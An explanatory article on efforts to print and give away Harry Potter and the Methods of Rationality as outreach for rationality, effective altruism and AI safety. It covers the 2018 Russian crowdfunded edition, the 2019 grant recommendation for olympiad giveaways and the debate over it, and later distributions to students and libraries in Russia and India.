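# Printing and giving away Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality as outreach

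## The novel and the crowdfunded Russian edition

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, usually shortened to HPMOR, is a fan novel by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He published it free online in instalments between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, making it over twice as long as J. K. Rowling's longest Harry Potter book. Fans have translated all or part of it into more than a dozen languages.

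Supporters have also printed the novel and given away thousands of copies to libraries and to school pupils and students, many of whom had won prizes in academic competitions. They hoped that some readers would learn to reason better and go on to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the copies came from a Russian edition that Mikhail Samin, a Russian activist and entrepreneur, crowdfunded in 2018. People often confuse this with Mikhail Yagudin's 2019 plan to give the book to mathematics contestants, which was a separate project with its own funding.

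### The story and what it teaches

In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt Petunia has married an Oxford professor, and the couple raise the orphaned Harry on science and rational argument. At eleven he learns that magic exists and goes to Hogwarts expecting it to follow rules he can discover by experiment. The novel covers only his first year there. Harry tests spells with Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy, and their results lead Draco to doubt his belief that wizards from non-magical families are inferior. Harry also uses an idea from theoretical physics to develop a new kind of magic that transforms only part of an object.

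Yudkowsky used these episodes to explain introductory ideas from cognitive science, philosophy and the scientific method. In an early scene, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 obey a rule he has in mind, and lets her try other sets of three before she guesses the rule. She tries sets that fit her first idea, hears "yes" each time and grows confident, but she is wrong, because any three numbers in increasing order fit the rule. She should have tried a set that she expected to fail. Psychologists have used the same puzzle to study how people seek confirmation of what they already think.

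No AI system appears in the plot. The book contains a good deal of advice about evidence and a hero who sees saving everybody as his job, but no direct argument for worrying about AI. Anyone who gives it away to recruit AI researchers is therefore counting on readers to look for the author's other writing.

Readers disagreed about the novel early on. In 2011 *The Atlantic* described an uproar among fan fiction readers, some of whom thought it was brilliant and others blasphemous. In a 2014 *Washington Post* piece, the legal scholar William Baude called it the best Harry Potter book ever written. A *TechCrunch* writer in 2023 found it both entertaining and "really tedious", and compared its hero to a know-it-all from a television comedy. The disagreement matters for a giveaway because recipients have to get through about 1,900 printed pages.

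### The author's purpose

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and LessWrong, a web forum about how to think more accurately. The people and groups around the forum became known as the rationalist community. Many of them worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and work to prevent one is called AI safety. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend. The community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. When Emmett Shear briefly became head of OpenAI in November 2023, 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* reported that Yudkowsky had named a minor character after him, and described the novel as hugely popular among effective altruists.

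It is a little unclear how far Yudkowsky planned the book as outreach. He used it to promote LessWrong and the skills he wrote about there. Many chapters directed readers to his essays, and some asked for donations to the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs courses based on his work. But he told an interviewer that the plot had simply come to him while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. He could give practical reasons for using Harry Potter afterwards, such as the enormous audience that already knew the setting.

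A quarter of the 1,636 people who answered a 2013 survey of LessWrong's readers had found the site through the novel. That is a large share for one piece of fiction, but the survey reached only those who had stayed, so it doesn't measure how many people read the novel and did nothing further. James Miller, an economist who knew Yudkowsky and had donated to his institute, called the book an "excellent marketing strategy" in 2012. He also thought it "profoundly arrogant" to assume that people would agree with Yudkowsky once they became more rational, and added that he believed Yudkowsky was right.

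Yudkowsky (2015) made several requests of his readers in *Author's Note 119*, posted on 10 March, four days before the final chapter. He asked those connected with Worldcon, the science fiction convention, to nominate the novel for a Hugo Award the following year. He said that MIRI was looking for an executive and was "very much looking for competent mathematicians" to do technical work on alignment. He also asked whether any reader could put him in touch with Rowling or, failing that, with the actor Daniel Radcliffe. He wanted permission to publish the novel as a book, perhaps under a changed title, with all profits going to a British charity. He did not expect to succeed, but he had a rule about trying before giving up.

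In the same note, Yudkowsky made the remark that best anticipates the later giveaways. He was complaining that some of his plans take too long to explain, and asked readers to imagine him trying to justify, in a few words, using Harry Potter fan fiction to "recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists" into alignment research. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly world contest for school pupils, and its medallists are among the world's most gifted young mathematicians. So he had this audience in mind by 2015. But he mentioned it only as an aside in brackets, and gave no argument for the claim and no count of contestants who had come to MIRI this way.

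Yudkowsky also wrote that his fiction had both good and bad effects on public relations, that it attracted a sneering kind of critic, and that this hurt the projects associated with him. A person who hands the novel to a stranger's gifted child takes on some of that reputation too.

### Samin's campaign

Volunteers had translated the novel into Russian, and the translation was free to read online. Fans had already printed small runs. In the summer of 2018, Samin set out to produce a proper print edition with about 200 helpers, and with Lin Lobaryov, a former chief editor of the Russian fantasy magazine *Mir Fantastiki*, compiling the volumes.

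Samin's background was in activism more than publishing. For a year he headed the Russian Pastafarian Church, a self-described parody religion that campaigned for the separation of church and state, and he had already published its *Gospel of the Flying Spaghetti Monster* in Russian. His LessWrong profile also lists election observing, court cases won against the Russian government, and help for the Anti-Corruption Foundation of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He expects the authorities would imprison him if he returned to Russia. Income from audd.io, a company he founded, let him give more than $100,000 to EA causes, including over $60,000 to MIRI. He now runs two small nonprofits working on AI safety and governance. Because he was a committed supporter of the cause of the book's author, his reports about the project's value may be biased.

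The campaign opened on 17 July 2018 on Planeta.ru, Russia's largest crowdfunding site. Samin wanted 1.086 million rubles, then about $17,000, to print 1,000 copies, and raised it within 30 hours. By the time the campaign closed on 30 September, 7,278 people had contributed 11.4 million rubles (about $175,000, or roughly $24 each), ten and a half times the goal. The response surprised Yudkowsky, who wrote a new introduction for the edition.

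With that sum, it held the record for Russia's biggest crowdfunding project for one day, until a campaign on another site, CrowdRepublic, to publish the board game *Gloomhaven* in Russian overtook it. The organisers have continued to cite the record without mentioning that it lasted a day, both in a later announcement to olympiad winners, which appeared in English as prog.world's *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*, and in their other accounts. Samin has called it "the most funded crowdfunding campaign in Russian history" in his profile on an EA website, and he makes the same claim in his 2026 LessWrong profile. The claim was accurate only at the end of September 2018.

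The money raised shows that the novel already had thousands of keen Russian readers, because few people pay for three hardbacks of a text they can read for free unless they already know they like it. It is weaker evidence about people who had never heard of the book, whom the later giveaways would have to win over.

### Copyright and the duty to spend

Yudkowsky wrote the novel, but Rowling owns its characters and the world in which it is set. He could not avoid the problem by changing the names, as E. L. James did when she turned her *Twilight* fan fiction into *Fifty Shades of Grey*. When a journalist suggested this, Yudkowsky answered that many of his scenes make sense only when compared with the corresponding scenes in the original books. An ordinary commercial edition therefore needed Rowling's consent. Eksmo, a large Russian publisher, asked for it, and Rowling and her agents refused.

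Samin responded by printing without profit. In the discussion under *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (Samin, 2025), a much later forum post, he explained that he had committed to spending at least as much on books and shipping as the campaign brought in. The shipping could include deliveries to libraries and for educational purposes. Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, known for investigating the finances of Russian officials, helped to audit the campaign and check that it stayed non-commercial, which made a hidden profit less likely. But the foundation had ties to the project through Samin's own work for it, and Samin has said that Navalny's brother read the novel in prison.

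Such an audit can establish whether anybody made money, but not whether the edition was lawful. A copyright owner may object to free copies as well as sold ones, and Rowling's refusal to Eksmo gave Samin no permission. Backers had also paid money and received books. The edition seems to have depended on the rights holders' tolerance of fan work that earns nothing, and the limits of that tolerance are unclear. In a later comment on Manifund, a funding website for small projects, Samin warned others considering printing the novel that Rowling now limits printed fan fiction to 25 copies. He did not know how much she would mind a larger run, and suggested that they ask her agent if the question seemed important.

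The campaign raised about ten times its goal, but the no-profit rule meant Samin could not keep the surplus or spend it on another project, as a crowdfunding organiser normally could. He spent it on more books instead, printing 21,000 copies rather than 1,000. The money raised per copy fell from about 1,090 rubles at the original goal to about 540 at the final total, presumably because large print runs are cheaper per book. The same copyright restriction prevented him from selling the leftover copies.

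This is why Samin describes the remaining stock as "essentially for free". That is fair for books that are already printed and that nobody may sell, since the only cost left is postage. It would mislead anyone considering a new edition, who would have to pay for printing. It also leaves out the organisers' own later spending. By January 2025 the campaign money had run out, and they had put in about 2.2 million rubles more to send copies to prizewinners and libraries and to buy other books to go with them.

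### How many books, and for whom

Each copy is a set of three hardcover volumes of about 630 pages. Samin consistently puts the number of copies at 21,000, but he gave the number of volumes as 61,000 in the 2025 discussion and as 63,000 on his LessWrong profile. The higher figure is exactly three times the rounded print run. The lower one would mean about 20,300 complete sets, and could be a more precise count or a slip. Both figures circulate, and a reader who takes either for the number of complete copies will overstate the project's size threefold.

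The backers received 11,000 copies, according to Samin's post *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*. There were 7,278 backers, so many must have ordered more than one. Roughly 10,000 copies were left over, and Samin asked in the post for ideas about what to do with them.

In their announcement on prog.world, the organisers recalled promising during the fundraising to give the three volumes to school pupils and students who won olympiads, the Russian and international competitions in school subjects. Russian newspapers were already reporting in October 2018 that copies would go to libraries and to schools as olympiad prizes, so the backers knew that part of their money might buy books for other people. The promise to the prizewinners was not kept on any scale for several years. Samin dates the first parcels to them to December 2022.

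Samin has said that none of the money for the printing came from EA organisations or funds. He was replying to a critic who thought a $28,000 EA grant had paid for his books. That grant was for Yagudin's 2019 plan.

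## The 2019 plan to give copies to mathematics olympiad contestants

In early 2019 Mikhail Yagudin, of the group EA Russia, asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 to give copies of HPMOR to young mathematicians. The fund collects money from EA donors, and its managers recommend grants meant to improve the long-run future. That spring they recommended 23 of almost 100 applications, including Yagudin's, for a total of $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity responsible for the money, had to approve each grant before paying it. The managers posted their reasons on a public forum, where the book giveaway drew some of the sharpest criticism of the round.

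### What Yagudin proposed

Yagudin planned to give away copies at two contests, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv in April 2019 and the IMO in St Petersburg in the summer of 2020. The organisers of both had agreed orally to hand out the books as prizes. He expected to need about 200 copies for EGMO and 450 for the IMO. Each copy was a set of four hardcover volumes totalling about 2,000 pages.

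The books would come with a leaflet from the Center for Applied Rationality about SPARC and ESPR, two summer programmes on reasoning for mathematically gifted teenagers, both linked to the rationalist community. Yagudin wrote in the application that the giveaway would let the EA or rationalist communities "establish initial contact" with about 650 gifted students.

The budget was based on a price of $43 a copy, or $27,950 for 650 copies. When a forum user asked why the books cost so much, Yagudin said $43 was an upper bound, because he had applied before he knew the price of printing on demand. He now expected to pay $34 to $40 for each EGMO set, and less for the larger IMO order. At those prices the 200 copies for Kyiv would cost $6,800 to $8,000, so most of the money was meant for St Petersburg. Samin's Russian campaign had raised only about $8 for every copy it printed, which suggests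 how expensive a small run is.

### Habryka's case for the grant

Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and was one of the fund's managers, wrote the justification. He asked how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are the right people to receive it, and whether Yagudin's team could carry out the plan.

His evidence about readers came mostly from people he knew. He wrote that a substantial number of the community's leading figures had joined after feeling a deep connection to HPMOR, and that they credited it with much of their approach to the long-term future. They included some of that round's grant recipients and some of the managers awarding the grants. This is good evidence that the novel can change a career, but, like the 2013 LessWrong survey, it leaves out readers who did not stay involved. The leading figures may also have sought the book out, whereas contestants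 would receive it unasked at the end of a tiring week.

Habryka also had a theory of what the book teaches. Readers spend hundreds of pages following the thoughts of someone who forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis when the prediction fails. Yudkowsky built real findings about human error, genetics and probability into the rules of his world, so the characters need them to decide what to do. He also designed the plot so that an attentive reader could solve it before the end, and many did. Habryka thought the solvable plot was especially useful because people who want to influence the distant future have to treat the world as something they can understand. He added that the characters care deeply about humanity and act on it. He cited no test of whether people reason better after reading the book.

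He argued that olympiads select strongly for intelligence and, more weakly, for conscientiousness and creativity. Contestants are also young enough that they haven't yet chosen a university or a career. He had taken part in SPARC events and found the students there ambitious, altruistic and willing to help one another. When a commenter asked why the plan favoured mathematics over science and engineering, he answered that mathematics contestants could turn to SPARC and ESPR if the book inspired them, that the mathematics olympiad community was the largest and strongest, and that mathematical skill was the most transferable to problems such as AI alignment.

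Yagudin supported him with a figure from a 2018 paper by Agarwal and Gaule. They found that IMO gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best American departments. But gold medallists are a small minority of contestants, and the figure covers only success within mathematics, not whether such people would want to work on AI or be unusually good at it.

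Habryka was least sure about the team. He didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him, "which makes this the weakest link in the argument". Two things reassured him. He understood that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC, which gave similar books to similar students, and with the team behind the Russian edition. He also thought little could go wrong.

In the 2025 forum discussion, Samin wrote that he had been surprised to learn of the grant in 2019 and that the claim of coordination with his team was false. He is the person best placed to know, and the books fit his account, since his edition had three volumes and was printed in bulk, while Yagudin's had four and was printed on demand. If Samin is right, Habryka recommended the grant partly because of a partnership that did not exist, and the link with SPARC was his only other reason to trust a team he knew little about.

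### Outreach to minors

Many olympiad contestants are minors. Habryka wrote that anyone who tries to change the course of a young person's life should respect their autonomy and avoid putting them under social pressure that they may not have learned to cope with. He relied on the organisers, who would deal with the students, to safeguard them. He expected the organisers to have long experience of protecting minors and clear rules for contact with them.

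Habryka went further in the comments, writing that he cared little about whether the students joined the EA community compared with helping them think well and consider the long-term future. He thought that talking school pupils into joining would be "actively bad" for reasons of integrity. Another commenter agreed, and said it would be fine if readers concluded that EA had major flaws, provided they had reasoned their way there independently. Critics of the plan often overlook that Habryka ruled out the aim they attributed to him, and that gaining many new EA members would not have made the project a success by his own standard.

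The details of the plan fit that standard less well. Yagudin had written about contact between the students and the two communities, and the leaflet pointed to programmes linked to one of them. Habryka himself saw some value in telling contestants that a community concerned with the long-term future existed, and in their working with it. Yagudin also said that he had not approached the organisers as an effective altruist, because of the risk to EA's reputation. There is no sign that he deceived them, and those he dealt with had read the novel. But organisers can protect students from unwelcome influence only if they know who is giving the gift and what the giver hopes for, and it isn't clear that these organisers knew.

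### The forum debate

Morgan Lawless, a forum user, wrote the longest criticism. Effective altruists are meant to use evidence and careful analysis to find the best ways of helping others, and Lawless saw neither in a grant that merely seemed to feel right. Lawless thought a newcomer who read the justification would be disenchanted with the whole movement. Habryka replied that managers should fund whatever they believe will do the most good, even if they can't fully convey their reasons. They should then explain what they can and look for counterarguments, he said. He also noted that the fund's website advised donors who preferred established organisations to give elsewhere.

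That is a fair defence of speculative grants in general, but it does not resolve the narrower complaint about cost-effectiveness, because neither Habryka nor Yagudin estimated how many of the 650 students would finish the book or act differently afterwards.

Lawless also asked why students should get a novel that hardly mentions EA if the aim was to interest them in it. *Doing Good Better* and *The Life You Can Save* introduce the movement's ideas and cost much less, and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer is free online. Igor Terzic, another forum user, also thought there were cheaper ways to reach contestants, with material more directly about EA or AI. Yagudin replied that the organisers he had contacted knew and liked HPMOR, and he doubted that they would have given out any of the other books. Habryka added that students would be more likely to see those books as an attempt to recruit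 them. So HPMOR may well have been the only book that could reach contestants as an official prize, though this doesn't show that the prize was worth $43.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether the winners needed the lesson. Lawless argued that people who had just won a mathematics olympiad surely reasoned well already. Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong with Habryka, answered that there are many levels of skill above theirs. As a student at Oxford, he had met people who could calculate very effectively but could not apply the mathematics or say precisely what they had done. His example of the clear thinking he had in mind was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom politicians and the heads of AI companies consult. He considered the grant one of the safest bets in the round. Habryka agreed, having taken part in SPARC events that tried to teach such skills to olympiad winners. He argued that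 a few exceptional people account for much of intellectual progress, so even a small improvement in their judgement would be valuable.

Pace and Habryka were probably right that skill at contest problems is different from good judgement about the world, but their examples don't show that a novel can teach that judgement. SPARC is an in-person summer programme, and nobody in the debate cited an olympiad winner whose judgement had measurably improved after reading HPMOR alone.

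Lawless also worried that EA Russia had promised books before it had any money, and asked what would happen to the $28,000 it would otherwise have spent. Yagudin explained that he had promised nothing and had only asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor. Habryka said that without a sponsor there would have been no books.

Terzic also disputed Habryka's view that the grant had little downside, and saw a significant risk to the fund's reputation. Another user said the risk might come from people who think the novel is poorly written or who are put off by fan fiction in general. Habryka answered that the books would carry no obvious link to EA, and that the novel was already fairly well known among olympiad contestants. He didn't think much would be lost if a few of them came to dislike it. The contestants' familiarity with the novel also counts against the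 plan, since those most likely to enjoy it were also the most likely to have read it already.

Much of the ridicule came from people who were not intended recipients, including users of SneerClub, a Reddit forum devoted to mocking the rationalist community. In a thread called *Let's use $30,000 dollars to give away (already freely available) Harry Potter*, they gleefully quoted Habryka's remarks about the team, and one called the prize "laughably condescending" to people who knew more mathematics than Yudkowsky. Another user checked Habryka's statement that HPMOR had more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on FanFiction.net, and found one with 37,308 reviews against HPMOR's 34,692. One reader believed that the money would pay for only two copies. The users attacked Habryka's published reasoning as much as the gift. A commenter on the EA forum had warned of this kind of reaction, and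 concluded that the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all.

### A full set or a short booklet

Supporters disagreed about how much of the book to give. One user, who estimated that a set would weigh about two kilograms and take up three litres, would have found it a nuisance to receive one without asking. Others preferred a booklet of the first 16 or 17 chapters, like the one used at rationality workshops, with the rest free to read online. Rob Bensinger worried that some students who would happily start a 200-page book might be intimidated by 1,800 pages. He suggested dividing the novel into six volumes and sending only the first two or three, with an email address for anyone who wanted more.

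Habryka favoured the full set. He put its extra cost at about $30 a student, and thought a good first impression on a top IMO performer was easily worth more than $50. He argued that a large prize would seem important, and that a student given only the first part would have to make the effort to ask for the rest. Students could also lend a printed set to friends. He had lent his own to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the book if given only a link or a few chapters. But he called the choice relatively close and said he wasn't very confident.

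It would have been easy to compare the two options by giving booklets to some students and full sets to others, then asking who had read on. Yagudin said there was no time to try this for EGMO, but he promised to take the suggestions into account for the IMO, which was more than a year away.

### Who paid

The Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant for copies of HPMOR but never paid it, although people often say it did. In *April 2019* (2019), the official record of the round, the fund's managers explain that a private donor decided to fund the project before CEA had reached a decision. They don't name the donor or say how much the donor gave.

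The totals agree with this. The managers first announced 23 grants worth $923,150, and the corrected record has 21 grants worth $875,150. The $48,000 difference is Yagudin's $28,000 plus a $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee, which another private donor took over after CEA declined to fund it.

The original announcement probably helped the mistake spread, because it had "Total distributed" above the justifications, although its opening lines said that the grants were only recommendations. The corrected record still lists Yagudin's name and the amount, under a line stating that CEA had not approved the grant. Readers could mistake this for a rejection, which would also be wrong. The grants database of EA Funds, the platform to which the fund belongs, still seems to list the project, perhaps because it includes recommendations as well as payments. The corrected record is the better source because it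 addresses this grant directly.

The correction makes some of the criticism moot, since the fund's donors did not pay for the books. Lawless's objections to the managers' judgement still apply, because the managers did recommend the grant.

### The copies in Kyiv

Joseph Myers (2019) describes books being given out at EGMO in *Observations on EGMO 2019*, his diary of the week, when he was working on the contest's computing and travelling with the British team. At the closing party on 12 April, he saw the organisers going round with many boxes of books, ticking countries off a list and giving each team leader four volumes for every medallist. He didn't know who had supplied them and wrote of "a mysterious entity", but the contest, the four hardback volumes and the way they were handed out all match Yagudin's plan.

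Myers was unhappy with the gift. The British deputy leader received sixteen volumes for her four medallists, some of whom had already left the party, and the team had to pass the books on the next morning. The volumes weighed about eight kilograms, by the estimate of the forum user who had worried about weight. Myers noted that a complaint about large and heavy gifts had already appeared in a report on the 2015 IMO, and that some medallists had flown in with suitcases just under the 20-kilogram limit. The British bags stayed within the limit.

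Myers's description of the purpose is more damaging. He wrote that the unknown givers were "attempting to recruit EGMO medallists to its cause" with their movement's "foundational text". Habryka had chosen HPMOR over more explicit books partly because he thought students would not see it as recruitment. Myers, an informed observer at the event, did see it that way, though he was an adult volunteer and may not have spoken for the contestants.

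Fewer students received the book than the plan had assumed. Habryka had noted in his justification that the organisers would give copies to all 650 participants, because everyone who got that far counted as a medallist. But according to EGMO's own record, only 112 of its 196 contestants won medals (19 gold, 37 silver and 56 bronze). If the organisers gave a set to each medallist, as Myers reported, they handed out about 112 copies, a little over half of the 200 planned. Yagudin may have printed fewer, or some may have been left over.

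### The copies for St Petersburg

The pandemic disrupted the larger part of the plan, though IMO 2020 still took place. The organisers explained in IMO 2020's *61st International Mathematical Olympiad Saint-Petersburg Russia* that they first postponed the contest from July to September, then moved it online when the pandemic did not recede. The IMO lists it as a "distributed" contest, run from St Petersburg between 19 and 28 September 2020, with 616 contestants from 105 countries. Samin has said that IMO 2020 was cancelled and that the recipients of the grant should therefore have returned most of the money.

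Samin is right as far as the books are concerned, because the contestants never gathered in St Petersburg and there was no closing party at which to hand them out. The city ran the contest again in July 2021, but the IMO records that as a distributed event too, so waiting a year would not have helped.

The organisers could have posted the books instead. In IMO 2020's *Important information about the winners of the Mariam Mirzakhani awards*, they said they would mail the winners of one special award a commemorative book about St Petersburg, signed by the city's governor. But they did not mention HPMOR, and posting a few souvenirs is much easier than sending 450 two-kilogram sets around the world. No public record shows that Yagudin printed the IMO copies, that any contestant received one, or what became of the money set aside for them. The money came from a private donor, so any refund would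 have been between him and the donor.

On this evidence, about 112 of the planned 650 copies reached students, or roughly one in six. Nobody appears to have published how many of those students read the book, applied to SPARC or ESPR, or later took an interest in AI safety. Samin doubted that the project had a way to contact them again. Two years later, Nuño Sempere reviewed the fund's grants from this period in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He published verdicts on only two named projects, neither of them Yagudin's, and kept the rest private to spare the grantees. Habryka said in 2019 that he was considering similar gifts for other competitions but wanted to see how this one turned out first.

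## Free copies for students and libraries in Russia and India, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022 Samin began sending his roughly 10,000 leftover copies of the Russian edition to olympiad winners, hoping to reach young people who might go on to do important work.

### How students got a copy

In an announcement on prog.world, the organisers offered the books to school and university students who had won certain olympiads. These included the IMO, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and other international and Russian contests in subjects such as biology, physics, chemistry and economics. Winners filled in a short form and received the three volumes by courier within a few days, or by post in a few weeks if they lived abroad. The announcement included a link to the free text for everyone else.

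Samin has said that students asked for every copy he sent them, unlike the medallists in Kyiv in 2019. The form also let the organisers contact each reader later. But people who request a long novel tend to already like the sound of it. Some had read it before, and for them the gift was mainly a nicer edition.

Four well-known people recommended the novel on the application page: Alexander Panchin, a science populariser who sits on the Russian Academy of Sciences' commission against pseudoscience; Vladimir Bragin, who coaches Moscow's team for the national mathematics olympiad; Dmitry Vetrov, a deep learning researcher at Moscow's Higher School of Economics; and the literary critic Galina Yuzefovich. In a comment on Manifund, Samin wrote that he had no idea how anyone could reach so many winners without sympathetic journalists, olympiad coaches and science writers. He added that the book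 had become prominent enough for Russia's most famous living science fiction author to speak against it.

Samin also hoped that media coverage of the offer would attract readers who didn't receive a printed copy. He guessed that 800 to 1,000 students would fill in the form and that up to 30,000 people might read the novel online, but stressed that these estimates were uncertain. If he was even roughly right about the online readers, the coverage may have brought the novel more readers than the printed copies did, but his later figures cover only those copies.

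The announcement was fairly open about its purpose. It described the novel as a popular introduction to critical thinking and effective altruism (EA), and expressed the hope that talented readers would "bring more value to the world". Yagudin, by contrast, had left EA out when he approached the olympiad organisers in 2019. The announcement did not, however, mention that emails about EA might follow, although the form may have.

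Winners in mathematics and computing could also request *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that machines built to pursue fixed goals become more dangerous as they grow more capable, and should remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Samin later added *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that humanity faces an unusually high risk of destroying itself and should make reducing that risk a priority. About 250 of the first 400 recipients requested *Human Compatible*, which suggests some curiosity about AI, though requesting a second free book takes little commitment.

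### From reader to effective altruist

Samin set out his theory of change in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*. A gifted student reads the novel and shares it with friends. The readers take up some of its values and habits of thought, which he considered close to those of EA. The organisers then email them about particular problems and about 80,000 Hours, a British organisation that advises people on careers that do good. Some readers then join the EA community and start work on the problem that interests them most.

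Samin started a project to translate the 80,000 Hours career guide into Russian, and originally planned to print the translation and send it with the novel. It appeared only in electronic form, so readers would learn about careers from an email they might not open.

His evidence was anecdotal. He wrote that most Russian effective altruists had come to the movement by reading HPMOR and then Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, and that many of them now worked full-time at EA organisations or as independent researchers. This makes it likely that the novel was the main way into EA for Russian speakers. But his evidence, like Habryka's for the 2019 grant, leaves out readers who did nothing further.

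The people in Samin's anecdote had also gone on to read the essays on their own. He was relying on emails to produce the same effect but offered no evidence that they could.

The last step had also become harder. Samin knew of no EA groups at Russian universities. There had been groups in some cities, but most of their organisers had left the country. The remaining Russian effective altruists mostly talked online, so a student won over by the novel would have had few people to meet.

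### Money, postage and the law

Samin put postage at $5 to $10 a copy within Russia and $40 to $100 abroad, though he later said delivery usually cost under $5. At the original rates, posting 7,000 copies would have cost $35,000 to $70,000 within Russia and at least $280,000 abroad. The price of foreign postage was a serious obstacle to one commenter's suggestion that he send books to Russian-speaking students across the former Soviet Union and at European universities. He also could not offer copies as a reward for donating to EA charities, because Russian residents could not transfer money out of the country.

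Samin was also in a hurry because of a new law. In 2013, Russia had banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" aimed at minors. President Putin signed a law extending the ban to adults on 5 December 2022, the same month Samin began sending out parcels. The law took effect immediately, and the country's largest bookselling chain soon began removing titles, as The Moscow Times' *Stores Pull LGBT-Themed Books as Putin Signs Expanded 'Gay Propaganda' Ban* (2022) reported. According to Global Voices' *First victims of anti-LGBTQ+ law in Russia are trans persons and books* (2023), the law forbids even the "demonstration" of such relationships, and one of the first investigations under it was into a publishing house.

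Samin wrote that it was "not obvious whether HPMOR is at risk", and that it was better to hand out many copies while he could. His worry was reasonable, because in one chapter some Hogwarts girls are charmed by the idea of a romance between Harry and Draco, and surprised that non-magical people might object. A strict official could treat a passage like that as forbidden, especially in a book for school pupils, even though the novel is not about sexuality.

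The restrictions have since become much harsher. Russia's Supreme Court declared a non-existent "international LGBT social movement" extremist in 2023. In July 2024 the state media regulator blocked Ficbook, the largest Russian-language archive of fan fiction, and the site then announced it would remove stories with gay and bisexual characters, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Written out* (2024). Publishers have also censored themselves. Mediazona's *Burned identity* (2025) describes how the publisher Individuum cut every reference to LGBT people from a translated work of political science. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Censory overload* (2026) cites a magazine editor who said in February 2026 that a publisher had objected to a mention of hermaphroditic snails in a book about animals.

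There is no public report of the authorities banning HPMOR or punishing anyone for distributing it. In early 2025 Samin wrote that Russia's largest broker had advertised the novel to celebrate the New Year, which a cautious company would be unlikely to do if it thought the book was illegal. Prosecutions are also fairly rare. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, cites a Supreme Court figure of 214 administrative cases in 2024 under the most commonly used of these laws. But it reports that security forces searched the homes of dozens of publishing employees in May 2025, so the risk to anyone handling books can change suddenly. Samin lives abroad, so most of that risk presumably falls on helpers still in Russia.

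### Where the Russian copies went

Samin sent 400 copies to winners in the first few weeks, and the organisers had delivered 550 by the time of their announcement. In August 2024 he reported that, in total, 1,400 copies had gone to olympiad winners, more than 1,000 to public libraries and hundreds to students of computer science and machine learning. He had also sent hundreds of copies of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*. More than 7,000 copies of HPMOR remained.

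Despite the hurry, he had given away only about 3,000 of his 10,000 spare copies in about twenty months. He had already passed his estimate of 1,000 winners, which suggests that he was running short of suitable people who wanted the book. The number of olympiad winners each year is limited, so he could reach more readers only by relaxing his criteria.

Libraries seemed like the easiest way to reach readers, since many people can borrow the same copy. Samin sent books to public libraries that filled in a form, but was reluctant to send them to libraries that hadn't asked. He thought few visitors would pick up the novel unless a librarian recommended it, and doubted that unrequested copies were worth even the postage. This is sensible, although a librarian's request doesn't show that anyone borrowed the book.

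Specialist schools were another possibility, and one forum user argued that pupils might trust a book more if it came from a local institution. Samin answered that some of these schools should already have it in their libraries. He worried that heads appointed by the government might react badly if they read it, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also preferred to give books directly to students because his whole plan depended on getting their contact details so he could send follow-up emails.

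Samin was more interested in finding other groups of able students. One idea was to give hundreds of copies to people completing a course at the Yandex School of Data Analysis, a leading Russian school of machine learning, in return for their email addresses. He hoped that graduates who knew about the alignment problem might one day help prevent Russia from starting an AI arms race. He later reported sending books to machine learning students, but did not say whether the school took part.

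A volunteer wrote a small hacking puzzle for finalists in the national cybersecurity olympiad who had not won a prize, and sent the novel to those who solved it. The organisers also gave copies to participants in the summer conference of the Tournament of Towns, a mathematics contest. A forum user suggested that this contest might be better at reaching clever children from remote places, who find it harder to get to the national olympiad. Samin thought that the olympiad organisers paid for travel, but the user had a point, since children in remote places may be less likely to hear of such competitions.

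Other suggestions included leaving copies in hotel bedrooms and on restaurant tables, and having a stall at a Harry Potter convention. Samin thought leaving books in hotels and restaurants would come close to spamming people. He wrote that if the novel were everywhere, he might be less interested in receiving it for winning a mathematics competition. He also ruled out students of foreign policy, because he thought people who chose that career in Russia often did not share his values and approaching them was too risky.

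### Prasad's giveaway in India

In India, Aditya Arpitha Prasad tried something similar, but he had no stock of printed books or list of famous admirers. Prasad was a doctoral student at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and already had a grant from CEA to build up the AI safety community in India. He had earlier helped the AI Alignment Awards, a prize programme for alignment research, run seminars and workshops at Indian universities. He and the programme's representatives gave away books, including copies of HPMOR that cost about $10 each, but he has not said how many.

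For the new project, Prasad asked for $4,500 to $9,000 on Manifund, enough for 300 to 600 books at $15 each, with better paper and binding than before. He received $1,000, which seems to have come through ACX Grants 2024, a funding round organised by the blogger Scott Alexander, though Prasad's reports mention only Manifund.

Prasad wrote that giving books to random people in the street was mostly a waste of paper. He planned to distribute 70 per cent of the copies at events in leading universities, whose entrance exams select for problem-solving, and at gatherings such as software conferences. The rest would go to schools, where he would ask each class which child was curious and widely read. This is a much looser criterion than winning an olympiad medal, and it depends on classmates' opinions of one another.

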